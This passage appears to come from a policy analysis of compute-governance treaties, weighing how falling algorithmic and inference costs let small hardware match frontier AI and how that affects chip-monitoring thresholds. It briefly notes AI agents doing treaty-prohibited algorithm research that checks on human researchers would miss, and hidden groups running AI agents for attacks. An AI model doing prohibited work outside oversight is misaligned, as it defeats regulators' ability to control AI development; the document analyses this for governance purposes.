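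For a regime that counts chips, a threefold yearly gain is a better guide than a 73-fold one, because a group that already owns a server benefits from software that needs fewer operations but not from a price war between cloud companies. If the gain is threefold, a job that needs eight chips today would need one after 1.9 years. At tenfold, this would take eleven months, and at 73-fold, about six.

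The memory needed probably shrinks more slowly than this. The better methods that Gundlach and colleagues count include designs that use only a few of a model's weights for each token, which saves arithmetic but not memory. However, models are getting smaller for a given amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that their size, relative to the usual Chinchilla rule, halves about every fifteen months.

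The most direct evidence is Epoch AI's finding that models running on a single gaming card could match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. A regime that covers inference would therefore have to start near the bottom of the table above. The strongest open-weight models already run on one server that wouldn't have to be registered under MIRI's treaty. Within a year or two, similar ability may fit on hardware that no government proposes to monitor, and a regime meant to cover a fixed ability would have to cover that hardware too.

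### Heavy inference as a brake

Ord gives the best reason to think that small machines will matter less than this. If AI shifts to heavy inference, the same chips do fewer tasks and the weights alone are less useful. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. A hundredfold rise in inference per task would cut that number to tens of thousands.

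Ord adds that the first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers they could replace. If so, governments would have time to see such systems demonstrated before they spread.

Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this at the frontier. The price of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because those models were larger or reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science test was associated with higher spending on inference, and the share was much smaller in mathematics and programming. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

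An ability that is expensive today gets cheaper. Suppose a new ability needs a hundred times more inference than a small group can afford. If better methods make inference 3 times more efficient each year, the group can afford it in about four years. At the 10-fold yearly fall in price, the wait is two years, and at Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold it is thirteen months. The need for heavy inference therefore delays access, which is useful, but doesn't prevent it permanently.

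It also does little to stop someone who needs only a few good results. AISI estimates that a long attack run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so an attack that took a hundred times as much inference would cost $4,600. That price would make a campaign against thousands of small businesses unprofitable, but a gang seeking one large ransom might easily pay it. Ord makes an exception for a few high-value tasks, such as searching for weapons information, for the same reason.

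Scher and Shah disagreed about how much inference costs matter. Scher left them out of his estimate partly because they are small compared with the budgets of many bad actors, citing a study in which a successful exploit cost about $24. Shah agreed that cost would hardly matter for catastrophically risky tasks, but he thought that models were still far from doing such tasks and that cost does matter for ordinary economic work.

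Ord also expects a shift towards inference to make data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls less effective, because inference can be spread over many sites. If he is right, a hidden group would run fewer agents, but they would be harder to find.

### When each effect wins

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, even as heavy inference increases the compute needed for the best ability available. Which trend matters more depends on what a government fears.

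If the danger is a fixed ability, a regime must cover smaller machines as time passes. A working exploit for an unpatched hospital system does the same damage whether or not better models exist elsewhere, and the hardware needed to produce it shrinks every year. The same is true of any ability that would be catastrophic if used once.

If the danger depends on staying near the frontier, Ord's effect is the stronger one for as long as the frontier keeps getting more expensive to run. A state that wanted a million of the best agents to speed up its weapons research would need a very large data centre, and it would need a larger one as inference costs rose. The same goes for an AI company that wanted to automate its own research. Rules for large sites, like Aguirre's cap on speed, would become more useful against these projects over time, and the spread of small machines would matter less.

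Defence against hacking falls between the two, since it depends partly on the gap between attackers' and defenders' models. A fixed level of ability is enough to hack organisations that patch slowly.

The best models now get more expensive to run over time, which works in the regime's favour. A treaty that stopped new training would end that trend, but engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run unless the treaty slowed that work too.

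### Whether limits on research could slow the fall

MIRI's treaty restricts research on more efficient training for this reason. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed the same, better methods alone would raise models' ability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 points a year at the frontier recently. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 points apart, so under a regime that capped training compute but didn't limit research, ability could rise by that much roughly every two years.

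Even a partial slowdown would help a great deal. In the 100,000-chip example, if the yearly gain were cut from sixfold to twofold, the fall to 10,000 chips would take 3.3 years instead of 1.3, and the fall to sixteen would take about 12.6 years instead of 4.9. That would give governments time to find hidden chips, and many of those chips would wear out in the meantime.

How much a research ban could achieve depends on where the gains come from, and Epoch AI's review offers two explanations. If most of them came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, the cap would remove much of the gain without a research ban, because developers could no longer scale up. The LSTM experiment supports this explanation, with the limitations already described.

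If most of the gains come from better training data, a ban on new algorithms would miss them. Developers could keep filtering text, paying experts for examples and using existing models to write more, and the treaty's gap on synthetic data would become more serious. The cap would still help by preventing new frontier models that could be used to train smaller ones. But developers could keep using the best current models for that purpose for years.

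Research on running models more cheaply would be even harder to stop. Companies still allowed to serve existing models would have a strong incentive to do so with fewer chips, and much of that work is ordinary software engineering. Scher and Thiergart note that such improvements cut costs as soon as they are deployed, whereas a better training method takes effect only in the next training run. If a treaty allowed this work, the cost of running open-weight agents would keep falling at about its present rate.

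Scher and Thiergart also warn that people may automate work on algorithms relatively early, since it is mostly thinking and programming. AI agents could then do the prohibited work, which the treaty's checks on human researchers would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work the question of how far research bans could slow the fall, so no treaty can yet set its cluster threshold with much confidence about how long the threshold will last.
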